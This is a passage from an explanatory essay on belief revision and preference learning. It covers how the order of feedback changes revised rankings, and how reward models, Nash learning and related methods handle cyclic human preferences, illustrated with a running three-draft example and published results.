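Critics have also objected that minimal change can preserve too much. AGM's theory of giving up beliefs includes a postulate called recovery, under which removing a belief and then adding it back restores every belief lost with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source later confirms that she had a child, recovery restores the beliefs in both the son and the daughter, although the only evidence for them was the novel. One reply is to give up recovery by applying the theory only to beliefs held independently and discarding the others when they lose their support.

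Critics also make the opposite complaint, that AGM permits needlessly large losses. When a new sentence contradicts old beliefs, its revision postulates allow someone to discard every old belief and keep only the new sentence and its consequences. Defenders have added conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new sentence, and have shown that these conditions are compatible with the original postulates. Haret and Wallner's second postulate similarly protects comparisons that aren't part of any cycle, but the example of the ten drafts had no such comparisons.

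Almeida and Casals also point out that AGM requires an entrenchment ordering but gives little guidance on how to get one from users or data. They report the criticism that importance can depend on context, so a complete and transitive ordering may misrepresent it. A person might hold the preference for A over B more firmly than the preference for B over C when thinking about tone, but less firmly when thinking about confidentiality, in which case the entrenchment ordering would also need repair.

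## Why the order of revisions changes the result

Feedback often reaches a system piece by piece, so each revision starts from a preference that earlier revisions have changed. Suppose the three majority comparisons over drafts A, B and C arrive one at a time. The system always accepts the newest comparison and, if this completes a cycle, drops the oldest comparison in the cycle.

| Order of arrival | Dropped | Final ranking | Judgements contradicted |
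|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | A over B | B, C, A | 16 |
| A over B, C over A, B over C | A over B | B, C, A | 16 |
| B over C, A over B, C over A | B over C | C, A, B | 12 |
| B over C, C over A, A over B | B over C | C, A, B | 12 |
| C over A, A over B, B over C | C over A | A, B, C | 10 |
| C over A, B over C, A over B | C over A | A, B, C | 10 |

Every step is a minimal change. The first two comparisons never conflict, and the third forces the system to give up only one of them. Yet the six possible orders lead to three different rankings, with two orders leading to each, because the system always gives up the comparison that arrived first. If that is A over B, the result contradicts six more judgements than necessary.

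An order effect is a difference in the final preference that comes only from the sequence of inputs. A better rule for choosing which comparisons to drop would not remove it if the AI always accepts the newest one. The final ranking must then put A over B if that comparison arrives last, B over C if that one does, and C over A if that one does. No single ranking satisfies all three, so the final ranking has to depend on the order.

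If the comparisons keep repeating in the same order, the ranking never settles. After the first sequence in the table, the system ranks the drafts B, C, A. Repeating the comparison A over B changes the ranking to C, A, B. Repeating B over C then changes it to A, B, C, and repeating C over A returns it to B, C, A.

Order effects are sometimes desirable. If someone made the comparisons over several months while their taste changed, the newest ones are the best guide to what they want now. But if they made them all in one sitting, the system would discard a 9-to-1 majority just because of how a computer had shuffled the comparisons.

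### What the AGM postulates leave open

The AGM postulates govern a single revision. In *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, Booth and Meyer (2006) explain why they do not determine the result of the next one. They represent a person's state by a plausibility ordering, which ranks possible situations from most to least plausible. The person believes whatever holds in all the most plausible situations. After a new input, the postulates require the most plausible situations that fit it to be ranked first, but they do not restrict the order of the rest, and the next revision depends on that order.

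Revising a ranking by entrenchment leaves the same gap. When a preference for C over A changes the ranking from A, B, C to C, A, B, that preference becomes one of the new direct comparisons, but the old entrenchment ordering doesn't include it.

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1997. Each can be stated as a rule about beliefs after two inputs or, equivalently, as a rule about how one input may change the plausibility ordering.

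| | Beliefs after two inputs | Change to the ordering after one input |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If the second input implies the first, the first makes no difference. | Situations that fit the input keep their order among themselves. |
| C2 | If the second input contradicts the first, the first makes no difference. | Situations that do not fit the input keep their order among themselves. |
| C3 | If the second input alone would make the person believe the first, they believe the first after receiving both. | If a fitting situation was more plausible than a non-fitting one, it stays more plausible. |
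| C4 | If the second input alone would not make the person reject the first, they do not reject it after receiving both. | If a fitting situation was at least as plausible as a non-fitting one, it stays at least as plausible. |

Under C2, for example, someone who hears that C is better than A and then that A is better than C should end up with the same beliefs as if they had heard only the second report.

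### Three operators applied to one ordering

Many operators satisfy these postulates. Booth and Chandler (2018), in *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, define the three main ones:

- Natural revision moves the most plausible situations that fit the input to the top and changes nothing else.
- Restrained revision does the same, and also breaks ties lower down in favour of situations that fit the input.
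- Lexicographic revision puts every situation that fits the input above every situation that does not, keeping the old order within each group.

The comparison uses a system that believes someone ranks three drafts A, B, C from best to worst, written ABC in the table. The possible situations are the six rankings, and the system treats a ranking as less plausible the more pairs of drafts it reverses from ABC. The person then confirms that B is better than C.

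| | Most plausible | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | ABC | ACB, BAC | BCA, CAB | CBA | | |
| Natural | ABC | ACB, BAC | BCA, CAB | CBA | | |
| Restrained | ABC | BAC | ACB | BCA | CAB | CBA |
| Lexicographic | ABC | BAC | BCA | ACB | CAB | CBA |

The system believes the same ranking in every case, so the differences matter only when another input arrives. Suppose the person next states that C is better than A. Restrained and lexicographic revision both return the ranking B, C, A, which keeps the judgement the person confirmed earlier. Natural revision leaves the rankings B, C, A and C, A, B tied, as it would have done without that confirmation.

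Suppose instead that the person says C belongs in the middle. Lexicographic revision returns B, C, A, because it keeps B over C by giving up A over B. Natural and restrained revision return A, C, B, which reverses only one pair of the original ranking.

### The cost of changing least

Booth and Meyer point out that natural revision changes the ordering less than any other operator that satisfies the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, while lexicographic revision changes it most. But making the smallest change at each step can discard good information later. In an example from Darwiche and Pearl, someone sees an animal that looks like a bird, and then sees that it is red. An expert examines it and concludes that it is not a bird. Under natural revision, the person also stops believing that it is red, although the expert said nothing about colour.

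This happens because natural revision makes only the most plausible red situations more plausible, those with red birds. Other red animals remain as plausible as animals of other colours, so the person no longer has grounds to favour red once the expert has ruled out birds. If the expert had spoken first, the person would have ended up believing that the animal was red.

Booth and Meyer therefore add a postulate that excludes natural revision. It requires the person to believe the first input after receiving both, unless the second alone would make the person reject the first. Among the operators that meet this stronger standard, restrained revision makes the smallest changes.

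Keeping recent information can also go wrong. Suppose someone clearly sees a red creature, then a local tells them that any red creature there is a bird. The creature then comes closer and is plainly not a bird. Under lexicographic revision, the person keeps the local's rule because it is newer than the sighting, and concludes that the creature is not red. Under restrained revision, they keep believing that the creature is red and give up the rule, which seems right.

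But restrained revision can give questionable results too. Someone believes that either John or Mary committed a murder, but not both. They receive persuasive evidence against John, and then persuasive evidence against Mary. Under restrained revision, they conclude that only Mary did it. Darwiche and Pearl argue that the person should now suspect both, which is the result lexicographic revision gives.

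Liberatore (2021), in *On Mixed Iterated Revisions*, shows that natural revision can be correct even in the red bird example. A friend tells a hunter that there is a strange bird in a thicket, and a postman adds that he saw something red there. The hunter finds no bird and realises both were joking, so he has no reason to believe that anything red is there. The inputs and their order are the same as before, but giving up "red" is now correct. Liberatore concludes that a system should mix operators according to how it obtained each input, and treats the choice between them as a separate problem.

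The same choice arises in the arrival example. Suppose the system starts with all six rankings equally plausible, and receives A over B, B over C and C over A in that order. Lexicographic revision keeps the two newest comparisons and returns B, C, A, just as dropping the oldest did. Natural and restrained revision keep the oldest and newest comparisons and return C, A, B. When C over A arrives, they still treat C, A, B as more plausible than B, C, A because it agrees with A over B. Their results still depend on order, but only on which comparison arrives second.

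*On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2025) adds postulates until each sequence of revisions has only one possible result. The aim is for several agents managing city traffic to still agree after receiving the same evidence. The postulates determine which operator to use, but revising in a different order can still give a different result.

### When the order stops mattering

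Two inputs are sure to produce the same beliefs in either order under these conditions:

| Operator | Condition |
|---|---|
| Any operator that satisfies the AGM postulates, including natural revision | Each input is compatible with what the person would believe after accepting the other. |
| Restrained revision | At least one input is compatible with what the person would believe after accepting the other. |
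| Lexicographic revision | The inputs do not logically contradict each other. |

In each row, the order doesn't matter when the condition holds, because revising twice then gives the same beliefs as revising once by both inputs together. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* derives the first case from the AGM postulates alone, and Booth and Meyer prove the second.

The conditions guarantee the same beliefs but not the same underlying ordering. Under lexicographic revision, the preferences "A over B" and "B over C" produce the ranking A, B, C in whichever order the system receives them. If it then receives "C over A", it drops the older of the first two preferences, so their order affects the ranking only after the third input.

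### Keeping the history, and what a system can forget

A system can avoid order effects by keeping every comparison and repairing the whole record each time. Repairing the thirty judgements with the fewest reversals gives the ranking A, B, C, whatever order the judgements arrived in. Paired comparisons take little storage, since the system needs only a tally for each pair, and twenty drafts have only 190 pairs. The larger drawbacks are that exact repair is NP-hard and that the system can no longer guarantee that it will accept a new comparison, so older votes may outweigh a correction the user has just given the assistant.

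More general statements are harder to store. Liberatore notes that the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of basic facts, so storing the full plausibility ordering soon becomes impractical. Storing the sequence of inputs takes less space, and he gives an algorithm that computes the current beliefs from it. But the sequence grows with every input, which raises the question of when a system can safely discard the oldest inputs.

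*Can we forget how we learned?* (Liberatore, 2024) shows when the oldest input in a sequence of lexicographic revisions is redundant, assuming that the system started with no beliefs. The oldest input is redundant exactly when knowing whether each later input is true always settles whether the oldest is true. With only two inputs, this happens in four cases: the older one is always true, always false, equivalent to the newer one, or equivalent to the newer one's negation. Checking for redundancy is coNP-complete even with two inputs.

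By this test, the rule at the start of the section discards too much. When a person states A over B, then B over C, then C over A, the rule drops A over B. Suppose the person later says that C is the worst of the three. This puts A and B above C but leaves their order open, so A over B is not redundant. Lexicographic revision with the full history returns A, B, C, while the system that dropped A over B cannot rank A against B.

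Repeated comparisons are much easier to discard, because a later judgement on the same pair makes an earlier one redundant, whether it repeats or reverses it. A lexicographic system therefore gets the same result if it keeps only the latest judgement on each pair. This loses the vote counts, which lexicographic revision never uses but which may matter by other standards. If the thirty judgements arrive in random order, B's single win over A has a one in ten chance of coming after A's nine wins and overriding them all.

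Some old inputs also have effects that later ones cannot undo. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, compares operators by the states they can reach through some sequence of revisions. Lexicographic revision can build any ordering from complete ignorance and can reverse the order of any two situations, but it can never make two situations equally plausible again once it has separated them. A system that uses it could not return to having no opinion between two rankings, even if the person had become undecided.

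### Accepting several inputs at once

Another remedy is to collect inputs in a batch and accept them together as one combined statement. Order within the batch then has no effect, although the order of the batches still does. The system also has to wait before it can use any of the feedback, and the inputs in a batch must be consistent with one another. The three majorities are inconsistent, so the system would still need another repair to decide which to accept.

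Combining statements can also make later revisions too drastic. *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* (Chandler and Booth, 2025) discusses an example in which someone learns that a circuit's adder and multiplier both work, and later learns that the multiplier does not. If they accepted "both work" as a single statement, the new information contradicts it, so C2 cancels the whole statement and they also stop believing that the adder works.

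Parallel revision instead accepts a set of inputs at the same time while keeping them separate. Chandler and Booth construct it in three steps:

1. Revise the original plausibility ordering by each input separately, which gives one ordering per input.
2. Merge these orderings by repeatedly taking the most plausible remaining situations from one or more of them and placing those situations next in the merged ordering.
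3. Revise the merged ordering by all the inputs together, because the merge alone may not make the person believe every input.

Suppose a system with no opinion about the drafts is told at the same time that A is better than B and that B is better than C, and later learns that C is better than B. If it stored the first two preferences as one statement, it would give up both. If it instead uses parallel revision and takes situations from every ordering at each merging step, it keeps A over B. The rankings A, C, B and C, A, B satisfy that original preference, so they stay above C, B, A, which satisfies neither.

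This approach requires more choices, since developers must pick an operator for the first step, a way of taking turns for the second and an operator for the third. A rule that keeps every input the new information doesn't contradict would be too simple. For example, Chandler and Booth imagine that a friend has made sure the adder works if and only if the multiplier does. Someone who then learns that the multiplier has failed should stop believing that the adder works, even though the two facts are logically independent.

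### Order effects in preference training

Similar effects may occur in AI training, depending on how it combines old and new feedback. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. It increases the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with a reference copy of the model. Developers can apply DPO in stages, training on one dataset at a time and using the model from each stage as the reference for the next.

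Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, prove that under ideal conditions the order of these stages makes no difference. Each dataset i adds a fixed amount f_i to the logarithm of a response's probability, apart from an adjustment that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. After all the stages,

final probability ∝ original probability × exp(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_n),

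and a sum is the same in any order. If one dataset raises A by 2 relative to B and another lowers it by 1, A ends up 1 higher either way. Unlike the revision operators, a new stage adds to the earlier ones and does not override them.

The ideal conditions require training to reach the exact optimum at every stage and each dataset to determine the relative scores of all possible responses. A dataset that compares only A with B fails the second condition because it does not determine C's score relative to theirs.

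Tamine and colleagues tested how well the result holds in practice. They divided the UltraFeedback dataset into nine sources. Using IPO, a close relative of DPO, they trained models from four families on three, six or nine sources, in three different orders each time. They also retrained models in the same order with different random seeds to measure ordinary variation. Changing the order never altered the models' preferences by more than twice that variation. This rules out large order effects in these experiments, but not effects somewhat larger than chance.

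Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) give a more direct comparison in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on two goals from each of four datasets, in both orders. Their accuracy measure is the share of test pairs on which training moved the model towards the preferred response, so 50% means no overall improvement over the original model.

| Dataset | Goal | Final accuracy if trained first | Final accuracy if trained last |
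|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 57.4% | 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 84.1% | 86.0% |

Six of the eight goals did better when they came last, but the largest difference was 3.8 percentage points. Bhandari and colleagues used a single random seed, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

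On HH-RLHF, accuracy on helpfulness fell from 66.1% to 55.4% when harmlessness training came second. Reversing the order raised the final figure only to 57.8%, because harmlessness training had already made the model worse at helpfulness. Measuring how much a model forgets between stages can therefore greatly overstate how much the order affects the final result.

Averages can also hide changes in individual comparisons. In the same run, the model's preference for the better response still grew stronger on 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs, while the largest losses were on pairs where it had been most confident. On UltraFeedback, where the two goals are compatible, about 80% of the pairs improved after the second stage, and the largest gains were on pairs where the model had been most confident.

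These two studies provide little evidence about contradictory feedback. Tamine and colleagues divided UltraFeedback by prompt, so no two sources could contain conflicting feedback on the same prompt. Bhandari and colleagues found no reversed labels between the two HH-RLHF datasets, and less than 1% of the prompts overlapped. Both studies mainly test whether learning one thing disturbs another. A more direct test of contradictory feedback would train copies of a model on A over B, B over C and C over A in all six orders, with several random seeds for each order.

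Some developers already choose the order deliberately. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes two methods, sDPO and MPO, that move from easier comparisons to harder ones. sDPO starts with the datasets that an initial model judges most accurately. Both methods assume that order affects the result, but using them does not measure that effect.

The order of questions can also affect people's answers, before any training begins. Someone who notices draft A's factual error while comparing it with C may judge A more harshly when they next compare it with B. Shuffling the recorded answers before training cannot undo this, because the earlier question has already changed the later answer. To detect this effect, researchers would have to vary the order of the questions and ask enough people to distinguish it from the inconsistency annotators show even when they judge the same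 item twice.

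## Training on cyclic feedback with and without a single reward score

Developers usually fit a reward model to all their comparisons at once instead of revising a ranking one comparison at a time. The model gives each answer a single score, and such scores cannot represent a cycle, so fitting the model repairs any cycle in the comparisons. Some newer methods keep the cycle and deal with the conflict only when the AI system chooses an answer.

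### The ranking that comes out of the scores

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability P(x over y) that the person prefers x to y depends only on the gap between their scores. Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that make the recorded judgements most likely, which is the same as maximising

Σ n(x, y) × log P(x over y),

where n(x, y) is the number of times the person preferred x to y.

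At the best scores, each draft's expected number of wins equals its actual number. So if every pair is compared the same number of times, a draft with more wins gets a higher score. Draft A has 13 wins, C has 9 and B has 8, so the ranking is A, C, B. Least squares gave the same ranking, which contradicts two of the three majorities.

| Preference | Recorded share | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
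| A over B | 90% | 67% |
| B over C | 70% | 47% |
| C over A | 60% | 37% |

The scores understate every majority by 23 percentage points. They reduce the person's clearest preference, A over B, from 9-to-1 to about 2-to-1. The order of B and C has almost no support, since giving them equal scores would make the recorded choices only about 3% less likely.

Some inconsistency is useful to this method because it keeps the scores finite. If the person had ranked A, B, C without exception, wider gaps between the scores would always fit the data better, so the scores would grow without limit unless the developer penalised large ones. The formula treats reversals as evidence that two answers are close in quality. That is reasonable if the person was wavering, but wrong if they reversed a preference because a different consideration came to mind.

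### How sampling changes the ranking

The ranking also depends on which pairs the person saw. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that if no scores fit the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each answer appears in the comparisons. If some scores do fit exactly, uneven sampling makes no difference, given enough data.

Developers often collect comparisons between answers that their current model writes. Suppose the person's preferences stay at 90%, 70% and 60%, but the model writes one draft ten times as often as each of the others. Fitting scores to a large number of comparisons then gives these rankings:

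| Draft the model mostly writes | Ranking |
|---|---|
| None (all equally often) | A, C, B |
| A | C, A, B |
| C | B, C, A |
| B | A, B, C |

When the model mostly writes A, the scores mainly reflect how B and C do against A, so C ranks highest because it beats A. A developer who starts with even sampling would train the model towards A. If the developer then repeatedly collected fresh comparisons, fitted a new reward model and retrained the model on it, C would rank first, then B, then A again, even though the person's preferences had not changed. Pooling old and new comparisons would dampen this effect, but the ranking would still depend on the mixture.

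### Hidden differences between people

Feedback from many people usually reaches the reward model without information about who gave it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The term covers differences between annotators, differences in labelling instructions, and one person's noisy or irrational judgements.

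They prove that if developers sample pairs evenly, a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer wins against the others. For the drafts, this is 65% for A, 45% for C and 40% for B. The theorem applies whatever produced the probabilities, so the ranking is calculated the same way for one person's contradictory preferences as for a disagreement between thousands of people.

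For a group, the option with the highest Borda count may not be the one that benefits people most on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant that can mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and lose 1 point each because the information slightly annoys them, while everyone else gains 10 points. Mentioning the grant brings an average benefit of 1.2 points, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives a higher score to leaving it out. No method can always recover average benefits from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't record how much people care. Giving less weight to strong feelings can also be an advantage, since the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

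The two rankings agree if each answer's value varies randomly around its average, independently and in the same way for every answer, and the distribution is not too unusual. This could describe an annotator who makes occasional slips. But the better answer would then win a majority against every worse one, so a majority cycle could arise only by chance in a small sample. When a cycle is real, these assumptions therefore fail and can't justify the reward model's ranking.

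Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a method that keeps track of the conflict by learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one score. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They then checked how often each reward model scored a harmful response higher than a safe one on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

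| Training data and method | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, low end of the score range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the low end of the range penalises answers that do well by one standard and badly by the other. It nearly halved the failures but lowered helpfulness by two points. The conflict came from combining two sets of instructions, so the result does not show how the method would handle a single annotator's cyclic preferences.

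### How much average benefit a group can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss to a group directly. They define a method's distortion as the worst case, over all possible groups of users, of

best achievable average utility / average utility after training.

A distortion of 1 means that the method always does as well as possible. Each user in the model has coherent utilities between 0 and 1. Users choose according to their own Bradley–Terry formulas, in which β measures how reliably they pick the option they like more. If a user picks their least favourite option over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

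They compare RLHF with Nash learning, which trains a model to do at least as well as any competing model in head-to-head comparisons.

| Method | Distortion if training can change the model freely | Distortion if the model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β for large β, at most about β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

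At β = 4.6, Nash learning's distortion is 2.34, so it always achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility. With free training, the guarantee for RLHF is 18%. If each user makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee less distortion than Nash learning. The proof uses a small minority who care strongly about one answer and a majority who care slightly about all the others, with group sizes that make every comparison an even split. The data are then the same whichever answer matters most.

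The exponential loss arises when developers collect comparisons against answers that the trained model will rarely give. Suppose 96% of users value answer X at 0.22, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while the other 4% value only Y, at 1. The model almost never writes Z and has to stay close to its starting point, so training can only shift it between X and Y. But if nearly all the comparisons are against Z, Y wins 4.9% of the time and X wins 4.6%, so Y gets the higher score. Training then moves the model towards Y, even though X has a higher average utility (0.21 against 0.04) and about 70% of users would choose X over Y in a direct comparison.

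Gölz and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation is equivalent to RLHF in their setting and has the same distortion.

We can learn little from these results about a person who contradicts themselves. If one person had coherent utilities and chose by the Bradley–Terry formula, we could infer the differences between those utilities from enough comparisons, and the distortion would be 1. If the person's preferences really form a cycle, there are no utilities to measure distortion against, so it is undefined.

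### Several coherent scores instead of one

When people disagree, developers can fit several reward models and give each a weight. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) aim for a set in which the weighted share of reward models favouring one answer over another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Suppose the three annotators with the rankings A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B each get a reward model. Two of the three models then favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so the set reproduces the group's cycle even though each model ranks the answers consistently.

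Finding a set of reward models that matches the shares perfectly is NP-hard, but Halpern and colleagues prove that about 1/ε models are enough to bring the average squared error down to ε. The set need not match the actual people, because many different groups could have produced the same shares.

This approach cannot fully reproduce the thirty judgements, because no mixture of coherent rankings can produce their shares. The closest mixture by squared error puts weights of 14/30 on A > B > C, 11/30 on C > A > B and 5/30 on B > C > A, which gives 83% for A over B, 63% for B over C and 53% for C over A. This is much closer to the judgements than a single reward model gets, but it represents the person as a group of people who each have a fixed ranking.

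### Preference models that keep the cycle

A preference model can keep the cycle by taking two answers as input and predicting which one the person would choose. The disadvantage is cost, since ranking K answers fully takes a number of predictions that grows with K². Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, instead process each answer once and represent it by a list of numbers. With two numbers (x, y) for each answer, the log odds that a person prefers answer i to answer j are

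s(i, j) = x_i × y_j − y_i × x_j.

If y is 1 for every answer, this reduces to x_i − x_j, the ordinary difference between scores. Letting y vary makes cycles possible. For example, giving A the numbers (1, 0), B (0, 2.20) and C (−0.39, −0.41) reproduces the 90%, 70% and 60% shares almost exactly.

But two numbers per draft cannot represent a fourth draft, D, that beats all three. If we draw each draft as an arrow from the centre of a circle, one draft beats another when the other lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Any drafts that D beats must therefore lie within the same half of the circle, but the arrows for A, B and C surround the centre, so no half contains all three. Longer lists of numbers can handle this case, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that for any fixed length, there is some cycle that cannot be represented alongside a draft that beats every member.

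*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* therefore adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part:

s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + cyclic part.

A large enough r puts D above the other three, however those three are related to each other. In theory, the scores hold everything a ranking can express and the cyclic part holds only the rest, as in the least-squares split. This separation requires the lists of numbers to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged 0.13 and −0.51, so the cyclic part had probably absorbed some of the ranking. A developer therefore could not safely use the cyclic part to measure how much the person contradicts themselves.

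### Choosing an answer while the cycle remains

A preference model that reproduces a cycle does not drift from the data, but the assistant still has to choose a draft to return. Munos and colleagues treat this choice as a game in which two players each pick a draft, and a player's payoff is the probability that the person prefers that player's draft to the other's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching on their own. The language model learns to play the equilibrium strategy, which may be to choose randomly among several drafts with set probabilities.

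For the three drafts, the winning margins as shares of the comparisons are 0.8 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of returning each draft. The lottery has to break even against any fixed draft:

- Against A: 0.2c − 0.8b = 0
- Against B: 0.8a − 0.4c = 0
- Against C: 0.4b − 0.2a = 0

The solution is A with probability 2/7, B with 1/7 and C with 4/7. C is the most likely draft, whereas the reward model ranks A first.

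Extra wins for a draft can lower its probability in the equilibrium. If A had beaten B by only 7 to 3, the probabilities would have been 40% for A, 20% for B and 40% for C, so the two additional wins over B make the assistant less likely to return A. They make B a worse choice in the game, which mainly helps C because only B beats C. With a reward model, extra wins for A raise A's score.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that the Nash approach is too pessimistic because it prepares for an opponent who always picks the most damaging alternative. Their method starts with one of the model's answers and repeatedly replaces it at random, favouring replacements that people prefer to the current answer. In one version, the chance of moving from x to y is proportional to

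(odds that y is preferred to x) × (probability that the original model writes y).

After enough steps, the chance of being at each answer settles down, and those chances become the new model's output probabilities.

In practice, Nash learning and RLHF also penalize moving far from the original model. Suppose the original model writes each draft equally often. The table shows the results of all three methods with preferences measured in log odds and a penalty weight of 1. The RLHF reward is each draft's average log odds.

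| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 55% | 19% | 26% |
| Markov chain | 42% | 24% | 34% |
| Nash learning | 45% | 18% | 37% |

All three now favour A. In Nash learning, C overtakes A only when the preferences count about twice as much relative to the penalty. Whether the methods favour A or C therefore depends on how far the developer lets training move the model, as well as on whether the method keeps the cycle.

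Koriyama and Liang prove that the three methods give nearly the same results when the part of the preferences that scores cannot express is small. The first step of the Markov chain then gives almost the same result as RLHF, and the second adds most of the effect of the cycle. Although the cycle in the drafts is large, two steps already give 44%, 21% and 35%, close to the final figures.

### What the experiments show

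Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts and had a larger model, PaLM 2, judge the summaries. They tried six settings of their Nash training algorithm, and the resulting models beat the RLHF model in 28.4% to 59.8% of comparisons. They warn that this is not a fair test of the two approaches, partly because Nash training used a preference model and RLHF used a reward model. The preference model agreed with human ratings slightly more often, at about 78% against 76%.

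The best model also beat each of the other 13 in the experiment, so a plain ranking could have identified it. Nash learning can perform better for reasons other than cycles. Munos and colleagues give an example in which scores fit the preferences perfectly, but because of limits on what the model can do, one policy has the highest average score and another has the best head-to-head record.

When Zhang and colleagues tested models directly on cyclic preferences, their own model predicted them almost perfectly, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. But the researchers built the cycles from existing ratings, so the test shows whether each model can represent cycles, but not how often people's preferences are cyclic.

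The differences are small on ordinary preference data. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* compares the approaches on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of several answers. The table gives the better result for methods tested at two sizes.

| Preference model | Built on Gemma-2B | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| Cyclic representation (Zhang and colleagues) | 56.40% | 70.08% |
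| Score plus cyclic part | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The combined model leads by about one point. Removing minor design features from it changed the results by a similar amount, and sometimes improved them. The benchmark also has right answers, so a more flexible model can score higher on it, but the score doesn't measure whether that model preserved a person's conflicting preferences.

The gains were larger when the researchers used these models to train a language model. With preference models built on Gemma-2B, the win rate on Arena-Hard was 40.9% for the single score, 42.1% for the cyclic representation and 46.8% for the combined model with a new training schedule. With a larger language model, Gemma-2-9B, the combined method scored 52.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 48.8% for the single score. GPT models judged the responses.

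Keeping the cycle may explain little of this, because the best results came from training that mostly followed a ranking. The schedule begins by doubling the weight of the ordinary score and ignoring the cyclic part. By the third and final round, the cyclic part has risen to only 42% of its full weight, and the score is still at 158%.

### Whether the person wants a lottery

A lottery over drafts avoids choosing a ranking, but the person only compared drafts with each other, so the thirty judgements don't show that they want a lottery. The Nash calculation fills this gap by assuming that a lottery's appeal against another option is the weighted average of how each draft in it does against that option. Someone who values predictability, or who would hate to receive the draft with the factual error, might reject the lottery and still stand by all thirty judgements.

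The case for randomising is stronger when the conflict is between people. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of users whose preferences together form a cycle. If the groups are almost equal in size, RLHF gives everyone the same answer, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes can change which answer that is. The Nash equilibrium gives each answer about a third of the time and shifts only gradually as the sizes change. Over many users, this spreads the benefits among the groups. It doesn't help one person asking for one draft, because there are no other groups to share the benefits with.

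The equilibrium lottery hedges against uncertainty about what the person would endorse. The person who puts accuracy first would get their favourite, C, with probability 4/7, whereas a system that followed the reward model would never return it. The person who dismisses the 6-to-4 result as wavering would get their favourite, A, with probability 2/7. If these two people are equally likely, the lottery returns the person's favourite 43% of the time, while always returning A, or always returning C, does so half the time. A fair coin toss between A and C would be a better hedge, since it gives each person an even chance. The lottery does worse because it returns B, which neither person would put first, one time in seven, and because it sets the probabilities from winning margins rather than from an estimate of which person is asking.

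A preference model that has kept the cycle can also be used without randomising. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a system with several reward models could show users a range of answers instead of sampling one. With a single person, an assistant could show A and C together and point out the factual error, so that the person could settle the conflict themselves.

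## Relabelling and filtering inconsistent feedback

Developers can also repair feedback before they train on it, by removing or changing the labels that look wrong. A label here is the record of which of two answers an annotator preferred. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. **Detect.** Developers flag labels that conflict with something they trust more. Often this is a reward model, and they flag a label if the model scores the rejected answer higher. Others fit a noise model, which estimates the chance that something reversed the label after the person had formed a preference. A cycle check looks for comparisons that form a loop, as Liu and colleagues did with the verdicts of AI judges.
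2. **Treat.** They drop the flagged labels, give them less weight or reverse them.
3. **Train.** They fit a new reward model, or train the language model directly, on the result.

The reward scores that best fit the thirty judgements about drafts A, B and C rank the drafts A, C, B from best to worst. They give a probability of 47% to a label for B over C, 37% to one for C over A and 33% to one for B over A. If a developer reverses every label whose probability falls below a cutoff, the choice of cutoff determines which of these labels are reversed.

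| Cutoff | Labels reversed | Record after cleaning | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | A beats B 10–0, A beats C 10–0, C beats B 10–0 | A, C, B |
| 40% | 7 | A beats B 10–0, A beats C 10–0, B beats C 7–3 | A, B, C |

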